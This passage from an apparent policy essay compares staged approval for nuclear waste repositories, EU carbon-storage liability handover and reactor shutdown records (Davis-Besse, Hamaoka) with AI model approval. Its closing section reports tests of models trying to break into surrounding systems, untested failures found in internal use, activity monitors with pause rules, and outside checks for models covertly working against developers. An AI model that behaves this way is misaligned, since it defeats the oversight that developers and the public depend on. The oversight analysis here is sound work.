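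The two mines show a gap in the NEA's scale, which measures the difficulty of retrieval mainly by the barriers an operator adds. Asse II is still open, yet BGE must dig a new shaft from the surface, a step the scale associates with a closed repository. At StocaMine, too, retrieval became harder because the store was deteriorating. Keeping a repository open therefore preserves the option of retrieval only if someone maintains the tunnels, the containers and the records.

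Onkalo and Cigéo are purpose-built, which makes the same kind of collapse much less likely. But a promise of retrieval could still fail within a century, because equipment and skills can disappear even if the rock is sound. While the tunnels are open, a regulator could test the promise by choosing a few packages every ten years and making the operator take them out, provided this does not damage the barriers.

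### Freedom for later generations, or work for them

The ethical case for retrievability is that later generations will have to live with the waste but have no say in how it is buried. They may have better ways to treat it, set stricter safety standards or want spent fuel as a resource. The NEA adds the practical argument that a public that would reject an irreversible project may accept a retrievable one, and that the waste stays on the surface if no project goes ahead.

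The case against retrievability is that the generations that used the electricity should finish disposing of the waste. If they leave the repository open, their successors must pay for its upkeep, train specialists and maintain institutions able to decide when to close it, even if they never want the waste back.

A later generation can seal an open repository fairly cheaply, but it can reopen a sealed one only at great expense. This favours waiting to seal, provided that the later generation is rich and stable enough to do either. A country at war might inherit the work of looking after an open repository without being free to choose what to do with it. Sealing also leaves some choice, because buried waste stays in one place, unlike the copies of a published AI model.

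The best time to close a repository depends on how much people are still learning from monitoring it. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that the first year of monitoring reveals a fault serious enough to justify retrieval, and that this chance halves every 20 years. Suppose also that the chance of abandonment stays at 1 in 1,000 a year, and that abandoning the repository would do as much harm as missing a fault. Keeping it open is then worth the risk for about 46 years. If the chance of abandonment were 1 in 4,000 a year, that period would be about 86 years. Counting upkeep and the danger to workers would shorten both periods.

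These numbers are also invented, but the comparison is more useful than a general preference for freedom or safety. It gives a government a reason to close the repository when further monitoring is unlikely to change the decision, even if some questions remain open. For example, keeping the tunnels open for another century would not help detect a fault that first appears in year 5,000, so the possibility of such a fault does not justify the delay.

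### Keeping only a small part under observation

An operator can treat parts of a repository differently. The NEA's 2011 report describes an observation period after the last package is in place, when the operator might monitor some areas, keep part of the waste accessible, and seal everything else.

Suppose an operator buries 6,000 packages and sets aside 60 of them in a separate monitored area. If a cable lets water past a seal in that area, it endangers 60 packages instead of 6,000. Far fewer tunnels need upkeep, and if the site were abandoned, much less waste would be left unsealed.

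The monitored packages must be kept in the same conditions as the rest. If the operator leaves them in open, ventilated tunnels, the measurements will show how metal behaves in air, while the other packages sit in wet clay without oxygen. The operator therefore has to seal the monitored cells as well and accept that some sensors will fail.

A small area is also better at revealing common faults than rare ones. It could reveal a mistake in the clay that affects every package, if the effects appear in time. But if one package in 1,000 has a bad weld, there is only about a 6 per cent chance that any of the 60 has one, although about six of the full 6,000 would have one.

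The compromise works best if the operator fills the monitored area first and seals the other areas in stages as results come in. If it sealed the main repository at once, a bad result from the 60 monitored packages would arrive when the other 5,940 were already at stage 4 or 5, and the operator would have to dig to reach them.

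## Handing over liability for stored carbon dioxide

A company that stores carbon dioxide underground in the European Union can eventually hand the site over to the state, much as SKB will when it has sealed its repository. It must first show that the gas has behaved as the company's model predicted. If it cannot, it stays responsible for the site. This consequence is firmer than the one under Subpart F, where a mismatch between measurements and predictions at Yucca Mountain leads only to a report.

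The company captures the gas at a factory, power station or gas field, compresses it until it is almost as dense as a liquid, and pumps it down a well into porous rock, usually more than 800 metres below the surface. The carbon dioxide is lighter than the salty water that already fills the pores, so it rises until it meets a caprock, a layer it cannot easily pass through, and spreads out underneath as a plume. Over the following centuries, some of the gas gets stuck in the pores, some dissolves and some turns into minerals.

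The pressure underground is usually highest while the company is pumping and falls afterwards, so the risk of cracking the caprock should fall too. A trouble-free early period is therefore better evidence of long-term safety for a storage site than for a copper canister that corrodes over millennia. The main exception is the wells, because their steel and cement deteriorate with age.

### The test in Article 18

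Article 18 of Directive 2009/31/EC, in *Chapter 4 Operation, Closure and Post-Closure Obligations*, sets four conditions for a handover:

- all available evidence indicates that the gas will stay completely and permanently contained;
- a minimum period has passed since closure, normally at least 20 years;
- the operator has met its financial obligations, including a payment towards later monitoring;
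- the operator has sealed the site and removed the injection equipment.

To meet the first condition, the operator must submit a report showing at least that the gas has behaved as modelled, that there is no detectable leakage, and that the site is moving towards long-term stability.

The competent authority, the body that regulates storage in each member state, decides whether to approve the handover. It must send its draft approval to the European Commission, which has four months to give an opinion. The authority can depart from the opinion but must explain why. Once the handover is approved, the authority takes over monitoring, repairs and the duty to surrender emission allowances if gas escapes. Routine inspections end, and the authority may reduce monitoring to a level that would still detect leaks or significant irregularities.

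The authority may shorten the 20-year minimum if it is convinced that the gas will stay contained. It has to be convinced of that before any handover, so the 20 years work mainly as a default. An authority that wants to observe the site for that long has to insist on it, and it can also set a longer period.

### What counts as a match

The directive does not specify how closely the model must match the measurements. The European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2009/31/EC on the Geological Storage of Carbon Dioxide* (2011) suggests tests, which are not legally binding. The European Commission (2024) has since updated its guidance. According to Isometric, a registry that issues carbon credits, the new edition keeps the five-year and ten-year periods in the table. The other details come from the 2011 edition.

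| What the operator must show | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|
| The gas behaves as modelled | The operator has not had to change its model of the rock significantly for five years, and the final model reproduces the site's whole history within the measurement error |
| No detectable leakage | Ten years without a leak, starting again after any successful repair |
| Movement towards stability | Pressure, plume movement and other key readings are close to the long-term values in the model, and are changing slowly and less each year |

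The periods can overlap and can begin before the site closes. The authority should specify the tolerance for each quantity when it grants the storage permit. For pressure, the guidance suggests that the modelled value might be within 5 per cent of the measured one.

Setting tolerances at the permit stage is a strength, because it gives the operator a pass mark before anyone knows the results. The NRC did not do this for Yucca Mountain, and Andra has yet to do it properly for Cigéo's pilot phase. But if the tolerance is based on measurement error, less accurate instruments make the test easier to pass. A model that misplaces the edge of the plume by 400 metres would pass if the survey is accurate only to within 500 metres, but fail if it is accurate to within 50. The authority should also set a minimum accuracy for the instruments.

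Another weakness is that the stability test takes its long-term values from the operator's own model. The guidance suggests, for example, defining a value as stable when it changes by less than a set percentage over 1,000 simulated years. A site can therefore approach the predicted value even if the model leaves out a slow leak.

The operator also has to run the model with less favourable assumptions. Any combination that produces a leak should be far from the expected values, for example two standard deviations away. A quantity that follows a bell curve still has about a 2 per cent chance of being at least that far out in the dangerous direction. This may be acceptable, but it is a much weaker assurance than "completely and permanently contained" suggests.

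A plume of stored carbon dioxide can count as stable while it is still moving. The European Commission would accept a plume that takes 100,000 years to rise through layers of silt and shale if 90 per cent of it dissolved or got trapped on the way. This is sensible, since no instrument could track all the gas, and dissolved gas is much less likely to escape.

### A model that engineers refit after every survey

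Engineers first build a static model, a three-dimensional picture of the rock. They base it on data from wells and seismic surveys, which map the rock using reflected sound waves. A second model simulates how gas and pressure will spread through the rock. During injection, gauges record the pressure, and repeated seismic surveys show where the gas has gone. If the observations differ significantly from the predictions, the engineers recalibrate the model and make new predictions.

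Recalibrating the model is good practice because wells sample only a tiny part of the rock and injection reveals much of the rest. But a model with enough adjustable quantities can match past measurements without having predicted them. The table follows an invented site where surveys can locate the edge of the plume to within 0.1 kilometres. Distances are measured from the well.

| Survey | Forecast made before the survey | Measured distance | Final model's value for that year |
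|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.8 km | 1.0 km | 1.0 km |
| Year 10 | 1.5 km | 1.8 km | 1.7 km |
| Year 15 | 2.2 km | 2.6 km | 2.6 km |
| Year 20 | 3.0 km | 3.5 km | 3.5 km |

The final model fits every survey, but every forecast was too low, and the error grew each time. An authority that saw only the last column would miss these errors. To avoid this problem, the guidance says that comparisons with history should test "the forecast (rather than just recalibrated backcasts)". A backcast is a model's estimate of what has already happened. Yet the guidance's own test of the site's whole history is a backcast with the final model.

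The five-year rule helps somewhat, because measurements from those years test a model that the engineers have largely not changed. But if the company in the example stopped injecting after year 20, the plume would probably slow down, so even a poor model might match the measurements for five years. The engineers could also keep adjusting the detailed variations in the model's rock, since the guidance does not count changes within the expected range as significant.

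A better test would use data that had not been used to fit the model. Before each survey, the operator would send the authority a forecast with a stated range, and the authority would keep it unchanged. The engineers could still use the new data to improve the model once the authority had scored the forecast. The final report would include every forecast, including those from models the operator had since abandoned.

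The forecasts should also do better than a simple guess, such as assuming that the plume will keep spreading at its recent rate. The authority could also ask for a harder test than waiting to see whether the forecasts hold. Isometric recommends a pressure fall-off test every two years, in which the operator stops pumping and records how quickly the pressure drops. The operator could use a model fitted only to plume surveys to predict the pressure curve before the test. The best time for such a test is during injection, when the operator can still change the conditions.

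A few successful forecasts would be weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model with an even chance of passing each test would pass four independent tests in a row about 6 per cent of the time, and tests on the same site are not fully independent. Good forecasts also provide little evidence of how well the model would predict a process that has yet to begin.

Offshore Norge, the Norwegian industry association, asked in its *Input to GD 3* (2023) whether a qualified third party's certification of the model should be adequate evidence of a match. An outside expert could find errors that the operator had missed, but one who examines only the final model faces the same problem as the authority. Certification would be much more useful if the certifier also held the forecasts.

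### Sleipner, Snøhvit, In Salah and Decatur

The Norwegian company Statoil, now Equinor, began injecting carbon dioxide at the Sleipner gas field in the North Sea in 1996, at a rate of nearly 1 million tonnes a year. A survey in 1999 showed that the carbon dioxide had spread into nine layers beneath thin beds of shale. In the top layer, it later moved north along a ridge under the caprock faster than early models had predicted.

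Modellers have since reproduced this in several ways, such as by making the sand more permeable or the gas warmer, or by slightly changing the shape of the caprock's underside. Models that fit the same surveys can still give different forecasts. Monitoring revealed the layers within three years, and Statoil could continue injecting because no one had detected a leak. Equinor has published data from several surveys, so outsiders can fit a model to the early ones and test how well it predicts the later ones.

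At Snøhvit, in the Barents Sea, the model's error mattered more. In 2008 Statoil started injecting carbon dioxide into the Tubåen formation, about 2,600 metres down. Barriers in the sandstone kept the gas from spreading as expected, and the pressure rose from about 290 bar towards the roughly 390 bar at which the rock would fracture. In 2011, after injecting about 1 million tonnes, Statoil used the same well to move injection to a shallower formation, Stø. Statoil could respond in time because its gauge measured pressure, which was what would have fractured the rock, and because it had another formation to use.

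The warning at In Salah, in Algeria, was less timely. BP, Statoil and the Algerian company Sonatrach injected about 3.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide there from 2004, into sandstone nearly 2 kilometres deep. Satellite radar showed the ground above the wells rising by about 5 millimetres a year. The uplift over one well formed two parallel ridges, which suggested that the pressure had opened a zone of fractures reaching into the lower part of the caprock. The companies reduced the pressure in 2010 and stopped injecting in 2011.

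No one detected gas escaping through the caprock, so the companies had a warning from monitoring before the worst outcome. But by the time they understood the pattern, the fractures had probably opened. They could stop adding pressure but had no practical way to restore the rock or remove the gas.

The food company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) stores carbon dioxide from its ethanol plant at Decatur, Illinois. The 2024 leak there came from a monitoring well. ADM found corrosion about 1,500 metres down the well, where gas and salty water had entered rock above the permitted zone. It estimated that about 8,000 tonnes had leaked. The EPA said that drinking water was not at risk, and ADM could plug the damaged section, but monitoring had not prevented the leak. ADM later paused injection after finding signs of a possible second leak.

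The gas at Decatur would have escaped even if the plume had matched ADM's model perfectly, because the fault was in a well's steel, which a test of the model's forecasts does not check. The European guidance has a separate requirement that every well, including monitoring wells, stay in good condition for ten years. That requirement deserves at least as much attention as the match with the model.

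All four companies learned about these problems while they were still operating the sites. At Snøhvit and In Salah, the main remedy was to stop injecting into the pressurized rock. A state that takes over a closed site does not have that option. It can still repair wells, or drill new ones and pump out water to lower the pressure. But the operator will have removed its injection equipment, and much of the gas will have dissolved or become trapped in the pores of the rock.

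### Handovers in Europe and the United States

No operator appears to have completed a handover under Article 18. The EU adopted the directive in 2009, so even a site that closed that year would not reach the normal 20-year minimum until 2029. The EU also has very little stored carbon dioxide to hand over. IOGP Europe (2026), which represents oil and gas producers, puts the EU's operating injection capacity at 25,000 tonnes a year, against a target of 50 million by 2030. That figure excludes Sleipner and Snøhvit, which are in Norway.

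National authorities are still learning how to issue storage permits, the first step towards an eventual transfer of liability. The Global CCS Institute's *CO2 Storage Permitting Process in the European Union* (2025) found that only a few EU countries had clear procedures for doing so. Most operators have yet to start injecting, so authorities can still make sealed forecasts a condition of the permit, which matters because the forecasts could not be recreated 40 years later.

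In the United States, the EPA's rules for storage wells are mainly meant to protect underground sources of drinking water. The operator must keep monitoring after injection ends until it can show that the carbon dioxide no longer endangers those sources. The EPA can then approve closure, but the federal government does not take over the operator's liability.

Some states do take over the liability. In North Dakota, an operator can apply for a certificate of completion starting ten years after injection ends. If the state grants it, the state takes ownership of the gas and responsibility for the site, and pays for later monitoring from a fund that operators have contributed to. Ten years is long enough to see the pressure start to fall and to repeat several surveys, but it leaves less time for slow corrosion in the wells to show up than Europe's normal minimum does.

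### Who should pay for a late leak

If a company knows that the state will take over liability, it has less reason to spend money preventing late leaks. Suppose a better grade of steel costs an extra 5 million euros and cuts the chance of a 200-million-euro leak from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is 6 million, so a company that would pay for any leak should buy the better steel. But if two thirds of that saving comes from leaks after the handover, the company saves only 2 million and, on purely financial grounds, should buy the cheaper steel.

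Article 18 reduces this problem by requiring the authority to recover its later costs from an operator that was at fault. Fault includes negligence, concealment and deficient data, so an operator that saves money by keeping poor records may have to pay later. To recover its costs, the authority would have to show what went wrong, perhaps decades later, and the company would have to still exist. Offshore Norge expects the data that operators hand over to be key to establishing what caused any later problem and who is liable.

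If nobody was at fault, the state pays most of the cost of a leak. The operator's payment must cover at least 30 years of monitoring after the handover, but the guidance sets no similar minimum for repairs or emission allowances. At an assumed price of 80 euros a tonne, allowances for a leak of 1 million tonnes would cost 80 million euros. Because the authority will take over the site, it has a better reason than most regulators to examine the evidence carefully. But the officials who approve the handover will probably have retired before any leak appears, and their government may want to reassure investors in other storage projects.

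The simplest alternative is to leave the operator liable forever. Offshore Norge argues that this already happens in part, because Article 18 transfers duties under only three EU laws. Claims under contracts, civil law or other EU laws stay with the operator and have no upper limit, which makes projects hard to finance. The complaint is reasonable, since a lender may refuse a small chance of an unlimited loss even when the expected cost is low. But neighbours may also rely on those laws for compensation, so a government that ended the operator's liability would need to accept such claims itself.

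Permanent liability would also give companies less reason to be careful than it seems to. A company that discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year treats a 200-million-euro leak in 50 years as a cost of about 17 million euros today. Collecting money from the company while it is still injecting carbon dioxide gives it a much stronger reason to be careful.

An authority could therefore accept a handover after about 20 years but make its terms depend on the site's record. An operator whose sealed forecasts had been accurate and whose wells were sound would pay the ordinary contribution. An operator whose forecasts had repeatedly missed would pay more or wait longer, even if its final model fitted every survey. This would give operators a financial reason to find out early if their models were wrong, but they might choose very wide forecast ranges to avoid missing. The authority would have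 to limit those ranges in the permit, before injection began.

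## How often regulators shut down licensed nuclear facilities

The conditions in a storage permit or any other conditional approval protect people only if an authority acts when something goes wrong. Power reactors offer the best record of whether authorities act, because hundreds have run for decades and each day of a shutdown costs the owner money.

A single total of closures would be misleading because reactors close for different reasons. A regulator can order a reactor to stop until the owner fixes a fault, or it can revoke the licence or refuse to renew it. Owners also stop reactors voluntarily, sometimes because they expect an order. Governments close reactors for political reasons, even when the owner has complied with its licence.

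### The count

The table lists well-known cases from five countries.

| Kind of closure | Case | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety order | United States, March 1979: errors in calculating whether pipes would survive an earthquake | 5 |
| Safety order | United States, 1987: operators asleep on duty at Peach Bottom | 2 |
| Safety order | France, 2016: suspected weak steel in steam generators | 5 |
| Safety order | France, 2017: an embankment at Tricastin that might fail in an earthquake and flood the site | 4 |
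| Restart refused | Japan, 2024: a possible active fault under Tsuruga 2 | 1 |
| Restart application withdrawn | Japan, 2026: manipulated earthquake data at Hamaoka | 2 |
| Stopped at the government's request | Japan, 2011: earthquake risk at Hamaoka | 3 |
| Political closure | Sweden, 1999 and 2005: Barsebäck | 2 |
| Political closure | Germany, 2011 to 2023: all remaining reactors | 17 |

These cases include 16 ordered shutdowns and one refusal, but no regulator in the table revoked the licence of a working reactor. The count is a minimum because it leaves out lesser-known orders and cases where a regulator kept a reactor shut after the owner had stopped it. It also leaves out WIPP, where DOE itself stopped disposal after the 2014 accident.

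David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, studied every case in which an American power reactor had closed for a year or more. He found 51 such outages among 130 reactors, according to *Reactors Prone to Long Closings, Study Finds* (Wald, 2006). In 36 of the outages, the owner had to fix equipment, procedures or training to restore an adequate level of safety. Another 11 were to replace major components, and four were to repair damage.

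By then American reactors had run for a total of about 3,100 years, according to *On The UCS Report* (2006), a post on the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes. There was one long safety outage for every 86 reactor-years and one ordered shutdown in the table for every 440 or so, which makes the outages about five times as common. The two counts overlap, because Peach Bottom stayed shut for about two years after the NRC ordered it to shut down.

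The two orders affected at most nine of the 58 reactors France had in 2016 and 2017. Of Japan's 57 commercial reactors, 13 were running in January 2026, 20 were offline and 24 were being dismantled, according to the Associated Press's *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026).

The American and French regulators stopped reactors that were producing electricity, but only until the owners had checked or corrected a particular problem. Japan's refusal at Tsuruga had no such limit, though that reactor had been idle since 2011. These cases show that regulators will interrupt a working reactor and keep an idle one shut, but they provide much less evidence that regulators will permanently close a working one.

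### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, is the best-documented case of a regulator preparing an order and then not issuing it. Most of what follows comes from *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The steel vessel that holds the fuel has a lid about 15 centimetres thick. Vertical tubes pass through the lid, and if one cracks, cooling water leaks out. The water contains boric acid, which can corrode the steel. After engineers found cracked tubes at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes thoroughly by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait.

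A thorough inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its planned refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff initially concluded that the plant failed several of the safety factors they were considering, and they drafted a shutdown order. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, they began drafting it around September 2001.

The NRC never issued the order. It compromised with FirstEnergy on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, 47 days after the NRC's own deadline and about six weeks before the date the company wanted. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account, quotes the staff's judgement that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until that date.

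On 7 March, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had corroded the steel down to a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick. The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted.

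The hole had probably been growing for several years, so the delay did not cause it. The NRC's more serious failure came earlier, when its inspectors at the plant knew about boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not realise what these signs could mean and did not fully report them. The agency also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. This weakens the NRC's argument that continuous inspection achieves the same ends as a ten-year review, although a review might have missed the hole too.

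GAO found that the process behind the delay lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so it used its guidance for changing a licence, which it did not always follow. It took more than a year to give a rationale for its decision. GAO and its consultants judged the NRC's risk estimate too low, but even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted.

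In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General found that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses had largely driven the delay. He also found that the agency seemed to have informally set an unreasonably high burden of proof, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant.

In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) complained that the draft report did not give a balanced view of its actions at Davis-Besse. The complaint was partly fair, because NRC staff were weighing a risk of cracked tubes and nobody had told them about a hole. But the NRC also rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance for shutdown decisions, though such guidance would have been useful whatever had happened at the plant.

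A delay of 47 days can be reasonable if the risk is low. If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, running it for another 47 days adds a chance of about 1 in 78,000. If the true yearly chance is 1 in 100, the same delay adds about 1 in 780. The decision therefore depended heavily on the risk estimate, which GAO's consultants found to be flawed.

### Who has to prove what

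If a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a reactor has a dangerous crack, the burden of proof decides whether the reactor can keep running. It must stop if the owner has to show that it is safe, but on the same evidence it can keep running if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous.

Davis-Besse had to shut down for the inspection that could have shown whether it was damaged. A regulator that demands proof of damage before it orders a shutdown may therefore never get it. The NRC's original request avoided this problem by making owners inspect by a fixed date or justify waiting. This stopped working when the agency accepted a justification that did not meet the NRC's own criteria.

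Putting the whole burden of proof on the owner could cause many needless outages, because almost any old plant has some possible fault that its owner cannot rule out. But the regulator could state in advance how much doubt it will tolerate for each kind of fault. Owners would then find it harder to negotiate a new standard when a shutdown is about to cost them money.

Revoking a licence requires even stronger justification. A 1988 Swedish government memorandum concluded that the state could revoke a reactor's licence only for serious and repeated breaches of the licence conditions or of regulations. This protects owners from arbitrary decisions, but it does not cover a reactor that meets every condition and turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought when the state set them. The French reactors were in roughly that position after Fukushima, and the regulator ordered upgrades.

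### Electricity, jobs and compensation

A country may need the electricity a reactor produces. When Sweden decided to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, Parliament allowed the second closure only once other sources or lower consumption could make up for the lost power. The government planned to close that reactor in 2001, but concluded in both 2000 and 2001 that the condition was not met, and the reactor closed only in 2005. A government closing a reactor for political reasons can wait four years, but a regulator worried about a cracked pipe can't, so a lack of spare capacity puts the regulator in a difficult position.

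Jobs also create pressure against a shutdown, because the people who would lose work live near the plant and are easy to identify, while nobody can name the people a shutdown would save from an accident. The work does not always end immediately. Staff at Barsebäck kept the closed plant safe until 2019, and large-scale dismantling began in 2020 and should take about eight years. Money already spent on a facility adds to the pressure, as it did at Onkalo.

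The owner may also claim compensation. After Fukushima, the German parliament set closing dates for all 17 of the country's remaining reactors, although the owners had not broken their licences. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about 2.4 billion euros in a deal that ended their lawsuits. That averages about 140 million euros per reactor, though the companies' claims varied widely.

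Sweden compensated Sydkraft, the owner of Barsebäck, for the plant's closure mainly by giving it a share of the output of another plant, Ringhals. The closure also shows that courts can delay even a government with clear legal powers. In February 1998 the government decided that the first reactor's right to operate would end that June. A court suspended the decision in May 1998, upheld it in June 1999 and let the reactor run until the end of November 1999. The decision to close the second reactor drew more than 300 appeals, all of which failed.

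Sweden now wants to reassure investors in new reactors. In June 2026 a government inquiry published its interim report, Kärnkraftsersättningsutredningen's *Rätt till ersättning vid avveckling av kärnkraft på grund av politiska beslut* (2026). It proposed that a company should be able to claim compensation if a political decision ends its project before routine operation, provided that it has applied for its licences. The state would pay for three things:

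- the company's actual expenses, including later ones that result from the closure;
- a reasonable return on its capital for the time the project tied it up;
- an estimated return on 20 years of routine operation, if trial operation had already begun.

The inquiry delivered its final report, SOU 2026:67, on 3 December 2026. It proposes that the state pay compensation when political decisions close reactors, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår statlig ersättning om kärnkraftsreaktorer avvecklas på grund av politiska beslut* (2026).

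A company that has kept to its licence should not bear the whole cost of a change of government, and it might never build if it had to. But if the state compensates owners for political closures, the law must distinguish those from safety closures. The interim report notes that Sweden's earlier laws gave no compensation when the state revoked a licence for safety reasons. If that stays the rule, an owner has a strong reason to describe any closure as political, and a government short of money has a reason to look for a safety breach to avoid paying.

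The German phase-out shows why the distinction can be hard to draw. Parliament acted for a safety reason, since an accident in Japan had changed its view of the risk, but no German owner had done anything wrong. A state could reduce such disputes by deciding, before it grants a licence, who pays if new knowledge makes a facility unacceptable. It should also leave the safety decision to a regulator that doesn't have to pay compensation.

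### Evidence that comes from the operator

A regulator can act only on faults it knows about, and it gets most of its information from the company it regulates. The Hamaoka case in Japan shows how badly this reliance can fail.

Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors there, and had to estimate the strongest shaking an earthquake could cause at the site. The company told the NRA, the Japanese regulator, that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. But its employees first picked the wave they wanted and then chose the other 19 to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

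Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant* reports that the company used a second method, in which it generated many sets of waves and selected one. It did this at least 105 times between 2012 and the 2021 financial year. A committee of outside lawyers later examined 225 suspect assessments and found misconduct in at least 208.

The NRA approved the shaking estimate in September 2023, according to The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*. A regulator that looked only at the 20 waves could confirm that the chosen one was closest to their average, but would not learn about the sets the company had discarded. A whistleblower told the NRA about the manipulation in February 2025. People had been reporting it to Chubu since 2018, but the company had done nothing.

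After confirming the falsification, the NRA halted the review in January 2026, and its chair said the whole process would have to start again or might end in rejection. Chubu withdrew its applications in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), and its president and chairman resigned. *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026), citing Japanese media, reported on 1 December that NRA officials had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year.

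The reactors had been off since 2011, so halting the review took no electricity off the grid. It is hard to know whether the NRA would have stopped two running reactors as quickly. The case is stronger evidence about detection, because one informant revealed what years of official review had missed. The NRA could make this kind of fraud much harder by choosing the assumptions for the 20 calculations itself, or by requiring the company to register them before running the model.

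### Whether rare orders mean that the threat works

Few shutdown orders could be a good sign that owners respect the regulator. An owner that expects an order will often prefer to shut down first, because it can then choose the date and avoid a public finding against it.

An industry official quoted by NEI Nuclear Notes said that owners had imposed many of the long American outages on themselves, which proved that "we only operate when we believe we can operate safely". He also objected that some of the cases dated from the 1960s and had little relevance to the modern industry.

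Davis-Besse gives this view some support. FirstEnergy wanted to run the reactor until the end of March, and the drafted order probably helped bring the shutdown forward by six weeks. The NRC then kept the reactor shut until 8 March 2004, when it approved the restart and issued a further order (NRC, *EA-03-214*, 2004). FirstEnergy kept its licence but could not run the reactor for two years. A regulator that can forbid a restart seldom needs to revoke a licence, so the lack of revocations is weak evidence that regulators are timid.

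Lochbaum drew the opposite conclusion from his own study. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, the Union of Concerned Scientists' summary of the study, attributes each long outage to an owner that failed to find and fix problems and an NRC that failed to notice, which let the problems multiply. Lochbaum also argued that inconsistent enforcement had made nuclear power both less safe and more expensive than necessary. On this view, a regulator that stepped in earlier would cause more short shutdowns and fewer long ones.

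An owner that shuts down its plant without being ordered to may have feared that an order was coming, or the plant may have been unfit to run. The same uncertainty arises when an AI company pauses its own work. Other evidence could distinguish between the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the threat works | If regulators hold back |
|---|---|---|
| When owners stop | Soon after the regulator raises a concern | After equipment fails or an outsider reports a fault |
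| What they find after stopping | Mostly small faults | Damage that has built up for years |
| What happens at other plants after an order | More owners stop to check for the same fault | Little changes |
| What inspectors find after a regulator drops a drafted order | Usually nothing serious | Often serious damage |

On the second row, the long outages support Lochbaum's view, since a plant that needs a year of safety repairs has probably been deteriorating for some time. But he counted only outages of a year or more. If the threat usually works, it produces stops of a few days or weeks, which his study would exclude. A fair test would also need the short outages, along with letters or minutes showing what the regulator had told each owner beforehand.

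The last row would be the most informative, because it covers cases where a regulator had serious doubts but let the plant run. Davis-Besse is one of these, and the result was alarming, but investigators studied it so closely because of what FirstEnergy found. If the NRC has dropped 20 drafted orders, its judgement has been fairly good if the other 19 plants turned out to be sound, but its policy has been dangerous if inspectors found serious damage at five of those 19. Regulators could publish a list of such drafts, with the later inspection results, once each case is closed.

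## Staged approval of AI models as practised and proposed

The company that trains an AI model usually also decides whether it is safe enough to release, whereas the regulators that shut down reactors did not own them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now use internal checks that resemble staged licensing. American and European laws impose reporting duties, and European Union law also allows regulators to intervene, but none of these laws requires a developer to obtain a licence first.

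### Written predictions

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on test results and safeguards, with each major model. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit. In October 2026 he argued that AI safety needs the rigour of a nuclear plant and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

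Even a careful system card mostly records how a model behaved in tests, rather than making predictions that could fail. An example of such a prediction is that the model will attempt an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks during its first three months of use.

OpenAI moved closer to staged approval in September 2026 with guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run of a leading model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

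The guidelines also call for a dissent report, in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This is a good safeguard against an operator that trusts its own model too much, and Subpart F of the Yucca Mountain rule has no equivalent. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

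### Measurements that could contradict them

OpenAI tested whether its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, would try to break into surrounding systems when given a very hard hacking exercise. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but as with canisters, a test record without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If OpenAI had run 300 tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of attempts would be 1 in 100, or 10,000 in a million such tasks.

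Tests can also miss a kind of failure completely. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways its pre-release tests had not captured. The company said it discovered the failures during limited internal use, paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited access.

Monitoring during use is therefore at least as important as testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The September guidelines go further and call for an automatic pause when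 nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

Until recently, only OpenAI could compare these measurements with its claims. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to check whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims. One is that no model has attempted this during internal use, which a single attempt in the logs could refute.

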